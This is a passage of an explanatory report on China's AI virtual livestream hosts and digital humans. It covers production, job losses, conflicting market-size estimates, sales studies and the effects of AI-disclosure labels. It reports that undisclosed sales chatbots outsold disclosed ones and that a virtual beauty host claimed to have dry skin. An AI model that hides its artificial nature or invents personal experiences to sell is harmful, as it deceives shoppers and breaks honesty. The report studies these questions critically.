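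The company's production system has two parts. One breaks down a text, chooses the scenes and generates the video. The other uploads the video to public platforms, collects the response and proposes changes for the next round. By the spring of 2026, the company's software had automatically made more than 40,000 videos across all its uses, plus about 63,000 minutes that the company counts separately.

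The accounts' many followers have brought in little direct income. In 2025 Silicon Intelligence earned about 1 million yuan, or 0.1% of its revenue, from all its digital humans based on well-known figures. That excludes sales of other products to customers who found the company through a Da Sima video, which is how the company says the accounts help. Someone running such an account without a product to sell would have to rely on sponsorship and advertising, and would compete with many similar accounts because production is so cheap.

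### What has happened to human hosts?

Roughly 15 million people in China call livestreaming their main job, according to industry association figures in Tech Times UK. Many of them sing, play games or chat, so the number who sell goods must be lower. There don't seem to be published figures for how many hosts have lost work to virtual ones, or how much hosts' pay has changed as a result.

The number of merchants with virtual hosts is a poor measure of how many human hosts have lost their jobs. Several might lose their jobs if a cosmetics brand replaces its night shift with virtual hosts, but none do if a tea grower who never had a presenter starts using one. JD's 70,000 merchants probably include both kinds, in unknown proportions.

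Xinhua's *Beyond livestream* (2026) reports that livestreaming supports work for more than 1.2 million people in Hangzhou, one of the main centres of the trade. In a survey there, workers' three biggest concerns were the settlement of their pay, social security, and whether they count as employees. They also worried about AI's possible effect on hosting jobs and the intense pace of work. Nearly 70% still hoped to build a long-term career in the city. The survey measured worry, which is an unreliable guide to whether or when people will lose their jobs.

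Any fall in hosts' pay would also be hard to blame on AI alone. Chinese retail sales in August 2026 were only 0.4% higher than a year earlier, and growth in livestream shopping has slowed. Brands with thin margins would be trying to spend less on hosts even without virtual ones.

JD claims that AI hosts cut the cost of running a livestream by 80% to 90%, and a saving anywhere near that size gives brands a strong reason to automate routine hosting. Famous hosts are probably safest. Ashley Dudarenok, who runs the digital consultancy Chozan, told AsiaOne that human hosts won't disappear completely, but that the less successful ones will have to use better tools or change occupation. Mo Daiqing, an analyst quoted by Asia News Network, is more hopeful and expects virtual hosts to take over repetitive work so that people can be more creative. That would help hosts whose employers want creative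 work more than those whose whole job is to read out product specifications.

Livestream hosts replaced by digital humans may not easily find work behind the camera. A large livestream can employ a director, planners, a camera crew and data analysts, according to Xinhua. When the host is virtual, someone still has to prepare the product information and check the results, but the camera crew has nothing to film.

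The evidence of lost work is stronger for actors, including some who would otherwise appear in ads, but it comes mostly from individual accounts. Greg Wollner, an actor and producer in Beijing, told reporters that work fell from three productions a week to none after ByteDance released its Seedance 2.0 video generator in February 2026. Li Xiaolong, a young actor in Shanghai, told China Daily that even day jobs that once paid more than 1,000 yuan have become hard to get. Li also blames tighter budgets and producers' preference for actors with a following.

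Some actors say that to keep their jobs they had to hand over voice recordings and detailed data about their appearance, which helped make their replacements, and that they lost their jobs anyway, according to gen-ai.news' *AI-generated videos are already displacing actors and livestreamers across China's entertainment industry* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times investigation. One well-known children's show host told reporters that the company had asked for approval of a virtual double in April 2026. The host felt "pinned against a wall" because the company could find other actors who would agree. The article also reports that labour disputes over AI are increasing.

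## How large is the industry, and how fast is it growing?

Chinese suppliers of AI digital humans probably earned between 2.4 and 6 billion yuan in 2025. One widely quoted total for that year is eight to twenty times as high, and another is more than a hundred times as high, mainly because the figures measure different things. Estimates of growth in 2025 range from about 20% to a little over 40%.

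Analysts could give different figures for the size of the digital human market depending on what they count. If the rice cooker company pays a supplier 55,000 yuan for a year's use of a virtual host, an analyst who counts only suppliers' revenue adds 55,000 yuan to the total. Another might also count payments to the artist who drew the company's mascot and the performer who moves it. A third might add some of the money that shoppers spend on rice cookers, which could come to millions of yuan.

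### The estimates side by side

The lowest figure comes from China Insights Consultancy, which Silicon Intelligence paid 500,000 yuan to study its industry. According to Silicon Intelligence's 2026 draft prospectus, the consultancy put the market at 2.0 billion yuan in 2024 and estimated 2.4 billion for 2025.

IDC, an international market research firm, estimated China's digital human market at 4.12 billion yuan in 2024, up 85.3% from 2023. It presented the findings at a forum in Wuxi, according to the technology news site Parameter. IDC's total for 2025 doesn't seem to be public, but if the market grew at the average rate in IDC's forecast, it reached about 5.9 billion yuan that year.

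A third estimate appeared in October 2026, in a "blue book" on internet advertising from the China National Institute of Standardization and Ocean Engine, ByteDance's advertising business. It put the market at 1.02 billion yuan in 2021 and 5.24 billion in 2025, according to a short news report, 东方财富网's *蓝皮书：数字人直播加速普及 AI数字人市场规模达52.4亿元* (2026).

The Chinese data company iiMedia Research publishes two much higher totals. Its "core market" is the revenue of the digital human business itself, and its "driven market" is the activity in related industries that iiMedia attributes to digital humans. iiMedia's industry report *2026-2027年中国虚拟数字人产业发展与消费行为洞察报告* has the latest figures for both. The technology news outlet QbitAI has forecast a market of 270 billion yuan by 2030.

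| Source | What it counts | Figure (billion yuan) | Forecast (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Insights | Suppliers' revenue from "digital human agents" | 2.0 in 2024; 2.4 in 2025 (estimate) | 15.5 in 2030 |
| IDC | AI digital humans | 4.12 in 2024 | About 25 in 2029 |
| Advertising blue book | "AI digital humans", with no published definition | 5.24 in 2025 | None |
| iiMedia, core market | The whole digital human business, including virtual idols | 33.92 in 2024; 48.06 in 2025 | 93.56 in 2030 |
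| iiMedia, driven market | Activity in related industries | 478.53 in 2024; 640.27 in 2025 | 1,046.86 in 2030 |
| QbitAI | Digital humans, scope unclear | None | 270 in 2030 |

QbitAI's forecast is nearly three times iiMedia's 2030 figure for the core market and about a quarter of its figure for the driven market, so it is presumably based on a different definition from either.

### Why the 2024 figures differ eightfold

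iiMedia's figure for the core market in 2024 is about eight times IDC's total, partly because IDC set out to measure something narrower. In an earlier study, IDC required a digital human to run on artificial intelligence, look human, and be able to perceive, interact and express itself, according to Zheng Xiangqi's (郑湘琪) news report *IDC:2026年中国AI数字人市场规模将达102.4亿元* (2022). IDC pointed out that many digital humans on the market didn't qualify, because people rather than AI controlled them.

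IDC's definition would exclude A-SOUL, the virtual girl group with a performer behind each member, but iiMedia's would include it. iiMedia describes the industry as covering everything from designing and modelling a character to operating it, with virtual idols, digital employees and virtual hosts as the main products. A concert by a virtual singer could therefore count towards iiMedia's core market but not IDC's.

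IDC may not have used the 2022 definition for its 2024 total. Parameter describes the sector as including models driven by motion capture, which suggests a wider scope. But that may be the site's own description of the industry rather than what IDC counted.

The difference in definitions also has to account for a gap of almost 30 billion yuan between the two totals in 2024. Virtual idols, the most obvious explanation, became less popular after the metaverse boom, while iiMedia's core market grew more than fivefold between 2021 and 2024. iiMedia labelled the 2021 totals "virtual idols" in its 2022 industry report, then labelled what looks like the same series "virtual humans" and later "digital humans". The series may have grown partly because iiMedia widened its definition, but outsiders can't check because iiMedia's public summaries don't divide the total by type of product.

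Estimates from China Insights and IDC also differ by a factor of two, although both focus on AI. The two also seem to disagree on who leads the market. Parameter names Baidu, SenseTime and Xiaoice as the dominant companies, while China Insights ranks Silicon Intelligence first, with 655.4 million yuan in 2024. A company matching Baidu's description ties with two others for fourth, with 100 million yuan.

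China Insights' definition favors its client, Silicon Intelligence, by counting all of the company's revenue for the year. The company's October 2025 prospectus confirms that the 655.4 million yuan is its total revenue, which includes a product line called "intelligent voice". A service that only talks on the telephone has no visual form and wouldn't count as a digital human under the CAC's draft.

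### How fast each market is growing

The growth rates are easier to compare than the totals because each rate compares a market with itself over time. Most of the rates below come from dividing one published total by another. The 85.3% rate and the 43.5% forecast are IDC's own. The forecast is consistent with the totals, because multiplying 4.12 billion by 1.435 five times gives about 25 billion.

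| Estimate | Latest yearly growth | Forecast average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| China Insights | About 20% in 2025 | 45% from 2025 to 2030 |
| IDC | 85.3% in 2024 | 43.5% from 2024 to 2029 |
| iiMedia, core market | 42% in 2025 | 14% from 2025 to 2030 |
| iiMedia, driven market | 34% in 2025 | 10% from 2025 to 2030 |

A market growing by 43.5% a year doubles in just under two years, compared with a little over five at 14%. If both IDC's and iiMedia's forecasts are right, the gap between their totals will shrink from eightfold in 2024 to a little over threefold in 2029. That could happen if AI replaces performers and animators, bringing more of iiMedia's broader market within IDC's narrower definition. Or the two companies may simply have made their forecasts separately without reconciling them.

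iiMedia's forecast has a sharp break in it. Its core market grew by 65% in 2024 and 42% in 2025, then slows to an average of 14%. Some slowdown is normal as an industry gets bigger, but this one is abrupt, and iiMedia still describes the growth as strong. The forecast for 2030 hasn't changed since iiMedia's 2025 industry report, which gave the same 93.56 billion yuan.

China Insights, by contrast, expects growth to speed up. The market it measures grew by roughly a quarter in 2024 and a fifth in 2025, but it forecasts 50% growth in 2026 and growth well above the recent rate in every later year. Much of the forecast growth in later years comes from what the prospectus calls "IP digital human agents", which are doubles of particular people, such as a doctor, a celebrity or a dead relative. China Insights expects their sales to grow by 231% a year to 3.9 billion yuan in 2030, a quarter of the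 whole market. That implies sales of only about 10 million yuan in 2025. Silicon Intelligence, the market leader, earned about 1 million yuan that year from doubles of well-known figures.

The rest of the forecast, which covers digital humans not modeled on a specific person, requires growth of about 37% a year. That is more believable, but still nearly twice the market's 2025 growth rate.

Silicon Intelligence also accounts for much of the growth so far. Its revenue rose from 222.8 million yuan in 2022 to 655.4 million in 2024. The rest of the market that China Insights measured grew from about 1.1 billion yuan to 1.4 billion over the same period. That is roughly 13% a year, a respectable rate but one that many far less publicized industries match.

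The company's revenue grew 11% year over year in the first half of 2025 and 28% in the second half, calculated from the full-year total. The company started selling automatically produced content in August 2025, which may explain some of the faster growth.

### Testing the figures

iiMedia's totals for 2025 are exactly the same as its old forecasts. In iiMedia Research's *2024年中国虚拟数字人产业发展白皮书* (2024), a white paper, the company predicted a core market of 48.06 billion yuan and a driven market of 640.27 billion for 2025. The 2026–27 report gives those same numbers as what the markets had reached.

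iiMedia very probably carried its forecasts over and changed the wording. A forecast made two years in advance might come close, but it would be extraordinary for two separate totals to be right to the nearest 10 million yuan in an industry where AI tools have changed so much since. The 2025 figures, and the 42% growth rate that depends on them, therefore reflect what iiMedia expected in 2024.

iiMedia bases the white paper's statistics mainly on interviews, surveys, desk research and its own models, and warns that the figures may not fully reflect the market. The warning is reasonable, but others who quote the numbers tend to leave it out.

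Company revenues are another check on iiMedia's estimate of the core market. The ten largest Chinese suppliers of digital human agents listed by China Insights earned about 1.6 billion yuan in total in 2024, less than 5% of iiMedia's estimate for that year. If iiMedia is right, more than 32 billion yuan went to smaller suppliers or to businesses that China Insights doesn't count, such as idol agencies and animation studios. Some of it surely did, but nobody seems to have published a list of companies that would account for close to the full amount.

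China Insights' own numbers also warrant some caution. The revenues it gives for Silicon Intelligence's nine closest Chinese rivals are all multiples of 10 million yuan, and three are exactly 100 million. These look like estimates, probably from the expert interviews that the prospectus lists among its sources.

Silicon Intelligence stood to gain from how the consultancy defined the market. A narrow definition gives the company a larger market share, and a fast-growing market makes its stock more attractive to investors. That doesn't make the total wrong, and this is the best-supported estimate because the company's accounts cover about a third of the market in both 2024 and 2025.

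The advertising blue book reports average growth of 52% a year from 2021 to 2025, slightly more than the 50.5% calculated from its own totals. More importantly, public accounts of the book don't give the source of its data. Its 2025 total of 5.24 billion yuan is in the same range as IDC's figures, so it could be an update of IDC's series or an independent estimate. If it is an update, the market grew by only 27% in 2025, well below the pace IDC forecast.

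### An old forecast and a tenfold error

An early forecast provides a limited test of IDC's record. In June 2022, IDC predicted that the Chinese market would reach 10.24 billion yuan in 2026. It later put the 2024 market at 4.12 billion yuan. At IDC's newer growth rate, the market would reach about 8.5 billion yuan in 2026, 17% below the original forecast. To reach 10.24 billion, it would have to grow by almost 58% a year for two years.

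IDC's 2022 forecast looks too high, but not by much for one made before ChatGPT came out. Whether it proves too high will depend on how IDC counts the 2026 market, since a change of definition could easily close the gap.

IDC put the market at 4.12 billion yuan in 2024. *Digital Humans in the Modern Chinese Market* (2026), an article on Marcus Endicott's website Meta-Guide, gives 41.2 billion yuan, four times IDC's old forecast for 2026. The higher figure is a translation error. Chinese reports count large sums in yi (亿), and one yi is 100 million. IDC's total was 41.2 yi, but the article keeps the digits and replaces "yi" with "billion".

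The mistake is easy to miss because the article converts the 2022 forecast correctly. It then compares that correct number with an inflated one and concludes that growth beat all expectations. In fact, the 2024 market was 40% of the size forecast for 2026. The same mistake turns iiMedia's figure for the core market from 33.92 billion yuan into 339.2 billion.

Converting the figures into dollars helps to catch such errors. Parameter gives IDC's 2024 total as both 4.1 billion yuan and 576 million US dollars, which agree. China Insights also gives a 2024 total of 4.1 billion yuan, but that figure covers the whole world, and China accounts for about half of it.

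### Numbers that measure something else

iiMedia also publishes a worldwide figure for livestream shopping with digital humans. It gives a "market size" of 49.28 billion US dollars in 2024 and forecasts 76.79 billion for 2026, which would mean growth of about 25% a year. It doesn't say whether this is the value of the goods sold or the revenue of the companies that supply the hosts.

iiMedia's worldwide figure of 49.28 billion dollars almost certainly counts the value of goods sold by virtual hosts rather than the revenue of the companies that supply the hosts. At the exchange rate Parameter used, it is about 350 billion yuan, ten times iiMedia's figure for China's core market in the same year, and suppliers can't have earned that much. If the figure does count goods, it includes the full price of every item sold, including items later returned, unless iiMedia subtracts them. Many of the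 buyers would have bought the same goods anyway from a human host or an ordinary product page. The figure also covers the whole world, so it can't be a measure of the Chinese industry.

Counts of registered companies are even less useful. The Meta-Guide article reports 413,000 new digital human companies in 2024, up 36.9% in a year, without naming its source. Such counts usually come from keyword searches of business registers, so they can include any company that lists digital humans among its possible activities. China Insights found only hundreds of suppliers worldwide. IDC's figure for the 2024 market, divided equally among 413,000 companies, comes to about 10,000 yuan each.

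Company registrations also don't measure survival. The same article reports that 60% to 70% of the digital human suppliers active in 2023 had disappeared by 2024. Both claims could be true, since a fashionable industry with low entry costs can attract new companies while many existing ones fail.

China Insights also estimates a "potential demand" of 81.7 million digital human agents in China, based on the number of jobs they could automate. This exactly equals the total workforce that the prospectus gives for six sectors: entertainment, finance, government, education, retail and health care. The estimate therefore assumes that digital humans could replace every teacher, nurse, shop assistant and civil servant in the count. It does not account for what the technology can do or what anyone would pay for it.

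In 2022, Beijing's city government published an action plan to promote the industry, *北京市促进数字人产业创新发展行动计划（2022-2025 年）*. The Meta-Guide article gives the plan's target as 50 billion yuan by 2025, and this figure does not seem to contain the tenfold error. At that size, Beijing's industry alone would be larger than iiMedia's core market for all of China and about twenty times the national market that China Insights measured.

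The plan's scope explains some of this. It treats digital humans as the leading example of "Internet 3.0", a successor to today's internet, and aims to build an industry around producing digital content and circulating digital assets. That could include virtual goods and media only loosely connected to digital humans. Officials also set targets partly to attract investment and encourage local departments to act, so an ambitious number can help them even if the city misses it. It isn't clear whether Beijing ever measured the result.

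### How much of it is selling and advertising?

None of the main estimates gives a separate total for virtual hosts, advertising avatars or virtual personas. Parameter notes that IDC's breakdown by industry is unclear, and iiMedia's public summaries don't include one. The advertising blue book's figure of 5.24 billion yuan covers AI digital humans in general. In a commentary on the blue book for investors, 和众汇富 (2026) warns against treating that total as revenue from digital human livestreams or using it to work out how many orders a particular company has.

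Video and livestream hosts may account for only a small share of the industry's revenue. They brought in 1.3% of Silicon Intelligence's revenue in 2025, which is the best hint available, though the company concentrates on telecoms companies and banks and so doesn't represent the whole industry. The second-largest supplier in China Insights' ranking, whose description matches Alibaba's cloud business, earned about 210 million yuan in 2024 and lists livestream shopping first among its main uses. But most of the ranked companies serve several industries, including government, education and health care, and the prospectus doesn't break down their revenue.

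Surveys of users make commerce look more important. In iiMedia's 2025 survey of companies, those using AI digital humans were mainly in e-commerce, health and welfare, education and finance, and almost 59% were small. These figures count companies rather than spending, and a bank with a custom system can easily spend more than a hundred small shops combined.

iiMedia also probably surveyed companies that were already interested in the technology. About 65% of the companies in the survey said they had used AI digital humans. China has tens of millions of companies, so if that share were typical, there would be far more users than suppliers' customer lists suggest. JD has one of the largest published user counts, at just over 70,000 merchants.

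Revenue is also becoming a worse guide to how many sellers use virtual hosts. After JD made its hosts free in December 2025, a shop that switched from a paid host to a free one reduced the industry's revenue even if it broadcast for just as long, while a shop new to virtual hosts could broadcast every night without adding to it. 和众汇富 expects competition to limit prices as tools for making advertising material become widely available, and lower prices would further weaken the connection between revenue and use.

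By contrast, Silicon Intelligence, the market leader, more than tripled its revenue between 2022 and 2025 while losing a quarter of its customers. Its customer count fell from 573 to 431, but average revenue per customer rose from about 390,000 yuan to 1.8 million. Someone who looked only at the industry totals would think digital humans were spreading fastest in call centres and banks, where the contracts are biggest, and might miss the small shops that are now getting them for free.

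## Do virtual hosts sell as well as human ones?

Virtual hosts usually sell less than human ones. In the best field study so far, human hosts clearly raised sales, while virtual hosts sold barely more than no host. The gap seems to narrow or close when a virtual host sells practical goods or can answer questions live. A shop may still profit from using a virtual host because it costs much less, particularly at hours when few people are watching.

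### Two famous broadcasts

Articles about virtual hosts often cite the same two broadcasts. On 16 April 2024, a digital double of JD's founder, Richard Liu, appeared on JD. On 15 June 2025, digital doubles of Luo Yonghao and a co-host appeared on Baidu's shopping service.

| | Richard Liu's double | Doubles of Luo Yonghao and co-host |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two sessions, each under an hour | More than six hours |
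| Views | Over 20 million | Over 13 million |
| Sales | 50 million yuan | Over 55 million yuan |
| Who reported the sales | JD | Baidu |

JD published its results in a blog post, *JD.com Debuts AI Digital Representative of Founder Richard Liu During Livestream* (2024). Liu's double mostly read from a script and answered no questions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's JD.com ramps up AI use on its platform*. But it offered steep discounts through lucky draws, and some people tuned in to see what an AI avatar looked like, SHINE's *CEO's digital avatar makes sales pitch during JD livestream* reports. JD's sales figure covers "the entire livestream", so it may include sales made while other hosts were on air.

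404 Media's *Chinese Livestreaming 'Virtual Human' Salespeople Are Outselling Their Human Counterparts* attributes the Luo figures to a Baidu press release. Baidu compared the doubles with Luo's own debut on the platform that May. TechNode's *Luo Yonghao's digital avatar draws over 13 million viewers* (2025) reports that the doubles did better in several electronics and food categories. Their total sales were about a tenth higher, but Luo sold more per hour. He took in just over 50 million yuan in a little more than four hours, or roughly 12 million yuan an hour, compared with 9 million for the doubles.

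The doubles seem to have started fast, passing within 26 minutes what the human Luo sold in an hour, according to AI在线's *Luo Yonghao's digital person achieves success in its first live broadcast*. If that was a typical hour for Luo, the doubles' sales must have slowed a good deal afterwards, perhaps because the novelty wore off or the best offers ran out.

An ordinary shop can't learn much from either event. Liu and Luo were already famous, and Luo's doubles went on air three days before the peak of the 618 festival, one of China's biggest annual sales. Baidu's total is gross merchandise value (GMV), which usually includes orders that are later cancelled or returned. Above all, nobody ran the same offers at the same hour with a different host, so there is no way to separate the doubles' effect on sales from that of the discounts and the hosts' fame.

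### What suppliers claim

JD also claims in its blog post that virtual hosts raise the order conversion rate, the share of viewers who order, by 30% in quiet periods such as late at night. If 10 viewers in every 1,000 ordered before, 13 would do so now. JD says virtual hosts take over once the human hosts have finished, so it is probably comparing them with having nobody on air. That would be easier to believe than a claim that they sell as well as a person.

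Lenovo's virtual host sold 2.3 times as much per day as its human hosts, according to a company figure repeated by Meta-Guide. But a virtual host can work all day. If Lenovo's was on air for 24 hours a day and the human hosts for eight, it sold about a quarter less per hour.

Meta-Guide also reports that JD's virtual hosts had brought more than 9,000 merchants over 14 billion yuan in "incremental sales" by late 2024, or about 1.5 million yuan per merchant. "Incremental" should mean sales that the merchants would not otherwise have made. Calculating this requires an estimate of what they would have sold without a virtual host, and any error in that estimate changes the total by the same amount.

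Claims about cost vary too. Lu (2024) reported in *Digital Incarnation of JD.Com Founder* that, in April 2024, JD put the cost of a virtual host at a tenth of a human one's. In a blog post published a day earlier, JD credited the control system behind its virtual hosts with cutting costs by only 30%. The two figures probably cover different things. A virtual host saves the presenter's wage, but the shop still has to choose products, set prices and pay for discounts. A JD executive told Lu that Liu's double had involved some extra spending on selecting merchandise.

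### When does the cheaper host pay?

Suppose the rice cooker company broadcasts for eight hours every night, or 2,920 hours a year. A human host paid 60 yuan an hour would cost 175,200 yuan a year. Wondershare's virtual hosts started at around 50,000 yuan a year in 2024, according to Dao Insights' *Liu Qiangdong's digital human debuts in livestream on JD.com App*. At that price, a virtual host would cost about 17 yuan an hour, 43 yuan an hour less than the human host.

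Suppose also that the company makes 20 yuan of profit on every 100 yuan of sales, before paying the host. (The wage and the profit margin are invented for the example.) The virtual host stops paying for itself once it loses the company more than 43 yuan of profit an hour, or about 214 yuan of sales. As a share of the human host's sales:

break-even fall = (human wage − virtual host's fee) ÷ (profit margin × human host's sales per hour)

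| Human host's sales per hour | Break-even fall, host at 50,000 yuan a year | Break-even fall, free host |
|---|---|---|
| 500 yuan | 43% | 60% |
| 1,000 yuan | 21% | 30% |
| 2,000 yuan | 11% | 15% |
| 10,000 yuan | 2% | 3% |

If a human host brings in 500 yuan an hour, a company can replace them with a virtual host that sells 40% less and still be better off. But when the human brings in 10,000 yuan an hour, even a slightly smaller percentage drop in sales costs the company more than it saves. The company might therefore use a human host during the busy evening hours and a virtual one after midnight.

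In the quietest hours, when the alternative is often no host at all, a human host paid 60 yuan an hour has to bring in 300 yuan of hourly sales that the shop's product pages would not have made on their own to break even. A virtual host at 17 yuan an hour needs only about 86 yuan. This helps explain why the virtual saleswoman for Brother printers at the start of the 404 Media article stays on air on Taobao even when nobody is watching.

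A virtual host saves a company less money if someone has to watch the comments, as with Wondershare's software on Douyin. If the company pays that person 43 yuan an hour for the whole night, it saves nothing.

### Evidence from real shops

The fairest test so far took place at a fashion retailer on Tmall, Alibaba's marketplace for brands. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues followed sales of 328 products before and after the retailer introduced virtual hosts. Virtual hosts promoted 72 of the products, human hosts promoted 74, and the other 182 had no host.

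Human hosts raised sales significantly, while virtual hosts did only slightly better than no host, according to UBC News' *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025). Yanwen Wang, one of the researchers, said more bluntly that there was "no lift in sales at all" unless the shop improved how its virtual hosts dealt with customers.

Comparing each product with its own earlier sales removes lasting differences between products, such as a coat being more popular than a scarf, but not the effect of how the retailer assigned products to hosts. If managers gave human hosts the items whose sales they expected to rise that season, some of the human hosts' advantage would come from good planning.

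The researchers then worked with a new online grocery shop on Tmall. They started with a basic cartoon host and added features to see which ones helped:

| Added feature | Items sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in real time | +25% | +86% |
| A lottery during the broadcast | +17% | +70% |
| A more human voice or appearance | Smaller gains | Smaller gains |

Only the live answers brought the virtual hosts level with human ones. Revenue rose much faster than the number of items sold, so the average item must have cost almost 50% more. Live answers may have reassured shoppers about expensive purchases, but the lottery had a similar effect without offering any reassurance. A few large orders could also have raised the average at a new shop. The 86% increase was measured against a basic cartoon host, so a shop whose host already answers questions is unlikely to see the same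 increase.

*From Avatars to Algorithms* (2026), a review of 41 studies on virtual hosts, includes one of 300 livestream rooms that used them. Rooms sold more when the host seemed trustworthy, expert and attractive, but less when the host was more interactive, which seems to contradict the grocery results. However, the study compared different rooms, and shops with confusing products may get more questions and fewer sales. The grocery researchers changed the host itself, so their result is the better guide to what a shop would gain by adding live answers.

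Si Xie, who studies information systems, examined more than 70,000 Chinese livestreams and found that adding an AI assistant raised sales by about 18%. These assistants are animated chatbots that work beside a human host or alone in quiet hours, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of replacing a human host. The gain steadily faded, according to George Mason University's *Would you rather buy from a cuddly chatbot, or the "Lipstick King"?* (2025). Xie's explanation is that shoppers spent less time watching as the assistants' answers improved, and may have bought less on impulse.

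In a randomised experiment on a large livestream platform, an AI chat assistant raised sales by only 3% but cut the return rate by 12.55%, apparently because shoppers knew more about what they were buying. Suppliers who report only GMV would miss this benefit.

### Which goods, and which shoppers?

Researchers often divide goods into those people buy mainly for use, such as rice cookers, and those they buy mainly for pleasure, such as perfume. *Machines vs. humans* (Yuan, Lü and Fang, 2025) compares AI and human hosts across both kinds of goods, using 924,036 products from 21,190 broadcasts in 123 livestream rooms.

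For practical goods, AI hosts could match human hosts on sales, but only for a short time. For pleasure goods, they couldn't match them, though they became more effective over time. Human hosts consistently drew more likes, comments and followers, which may help a shop's later broadcasts even if they don't produce immediate orders. The sample is far larger than the Tmall one, but the shops chose when to use each type of host.

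Four experiments with a total of 1,068 people had similar results. Participants were equally willing to buy practical goods from either kind of host, but preferred to buy pleasure goods from a human. The review attributes this preference to human hosts making the product easier to picture. Participants who believed that people's characters can change did not show the preference.

This may partly explain the poor result at the fashion shop, since people often buy clothes for pleasure and want to imagine wearing them. It also fits JD's advice to use virtual hosts for nursing beds, electric wheelchairs and oxygen concentrators, which need a lot of explanation and don't depend on a host's charm to sell.

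Shoppers also seem to ask virtual hosts more about discounts and human hosts more about the product. One study in the review found this by combining almost two million live comments from 30 brands with three experiments. Viewers tended to assume that a brand with a virtual host was trying to save money, so they looked for a bargain. Sales were better when virtual hosts handled discounted goods and human hosts introduced new ones.

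What the host says also affects whether people want to buy. In three experiments with a total of 633 people, descriptions that appealed to the senses made participants less willing to buy when they believed AI was running the virtual host, but more willing when they believed a person was. Shoppers seem to object to such descriptions from AI because it has never felt a face cream on its skin. This is a problem for software like Ottilie, Chen's beauty host, which told a shopper about its own dry skin.

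AI hosts may have an advantage when sales tactics are pushy. *AI vs. Human Streamers* (2026) describes two online experiments, each with 200 people who had watched livestreams before. In both, participants watched a 30-second Taobao-style broadcast selling a water cup from an invented brand. Half saw a human host, and half saw a digital copy of the same person reading the same script in an AI voice. In the first experiment, some participants also saw a coupon for 3 yuan off and a countdown timer.

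Participants rated the human host 0.79 points higher than the AI host on a seven-point scale of how hard the host was trying to persuade them, which made them more suspicious and less willing to buy. These reactions lowered willingness to buy from the human by 0.32 points relative to the AI when the timer was on screen, but had almost no effect without it. In the second experiment, the effect was stronger when the broadcast came from an independent host's account, where viewers expect the host to earn commission, than when it came from a brand's own account.

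The 0.32 points are only the part of the difference that comes from suspicion. A human host's warmth could still outweigh it, especially over several hours of talking. A cheap cup from an unknown brand was also about as favourable a product as an AI host could have, since buyers don't need to trust or like the seller much.

The evidence on appearance is less consistent. In *Who Sells Better?*, a highly realistic digital human sold better than a cartoon across several types of product, partly because it made viewers feel more positive and rate the goods more highly. Xie instead recommends cuddly mascots that viewers would find hard to leave. Laboratory experiments with 604 people suggest that lifelike behaviour increases willingness to buy only when the figure doesn't look very lifelike. That could be one reason live answers helped the cartoon grocer so much.

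The kind of shopper may matter too, but researchers have studied this less. In a survey of 663 people, human internet celebrities inspired more trust and more willingness to buy than AI hosts did, except among those who cared most about shopping for pleasure. This is compatible with the finding that human hosts are better at selling pleasure goods, because someone can enjoy shopping as entertainment, and so enjoy a virtual host, while buying something practical such as a kettle.

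Most of these experiments measured what people said they would buy after a short clip or a written scenario, with no money at stake. None of the 41 studies in the review showed evidence of preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance), and none released its data. Fewer than a third reported how large their effects were. The difference between practical and pleasure goods is more believable than most of the other results because it appears in both the experiments and real sales.

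### Does an AI label put shoppers off?

The CAC's draft would require a label for as long as a digital human is on display, so sellers have good reason to care how disclosure affects sales. The best-known evidence is Luo, Tong and colleagues' *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either chatbots or human workers. The calls were on behalf of a financial services company, and the chatbots followed a tightly structured script.

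When chatbots didn't disclose that they were chatbots, they sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, attributes the drop to customer pushback.

Livestream sellers probably don't face a loss on that scale. The customers in the experiment hadn't asked for a call, and they were told the caller was a chatbot before they heard the offer. Livestream viewers have chosen to watch and can see the product and the price. People have also had several years since then to get used to talking to AI.

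*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a newer and much larger field experiment, with more than 1.8 million consumers. It tested virtual influencers, which are closer to hosts and advertising avatars, and varied how human they looked and whether people were told they were AI. More human-looking influencers attracted more engagement. Disclosure reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video, especially when the influencer looked very realistic.

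A follow-up online experiment suggested that the label violated people's expectations, because they had taken the figure for a person. If that is the explanation, a realistic figure attracts more attention but also has more to lose from a label. A cartoon would lose less, because few people mistake it for a human. The doubles of Liu and Luo may also have avoided the problem, since their makers advertised them as AI and the technology was part of the attraction.

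However, clicks and three-second views don't measure purchases. A label may drive away mildly curious viewers who would never have bought anything. It could also discourage serious buyers, and the experiment's main measures don't distinguish between these groups.

Viewers are often unsure whether a virtual host is an AI or a person. In *AI vs. Human Streamers*, participants rated the host from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). The AI host averaged 3.52 in the first experiment, near the midpoint of 4, and the human host averaged only 5.05 in the second. Many viewers would therefore learn something from a clear label. In a high-pressure sale, a label might help the seller by making the host seem less greedy, but neither experiment compared the same AI host with and without one.

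*From Avatars to Algorithms*, a review of 41 studies, recommends disclosing whether a host is AI to keep viewers' trust. That could be good advice even if labels reduce sales, since a customer who discovers the truth later may not come back. But the review offers little direct evidence for it. On-screen labels aren't among the main variables it lists, and it found hardly any research that followed viewers over time.

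Nobody seems to have published a test of a label that stays on screen throughout a shopping broadcast. Such a label could work quite differently from a single announcement. It reaches people who join late and would miss an announcement at the start, but viewers may stop noticing it after a minute, as they do with a channel's logo. Its size and position probably matter too, because product pictures, coupons and comments compete for space on a phone screen.

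A platform could fairly easily test how labeling a digital host affects sales by showing the same broadcast to two random groups of viewers, one with the label and one without, and comparing their orders after returns. Where the law already requires a label, the platform could vary its size or wording instead. Douyin already makes sellers disclose digital hosts, so it may have useful sales records from before and after that rule.

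## What harm have commercial digital humans done?

The best-documented harm is impersonation. Sellers have used AI copies of an actress, a news presenter and a supermarket boss to promote goods those people never endorsed. Sellers have also invented experts, hidden that a host is artificial, and used employees' and performers' voices without permission. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for the number of these cases or the money shoppers lost.

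### Copies of famous people

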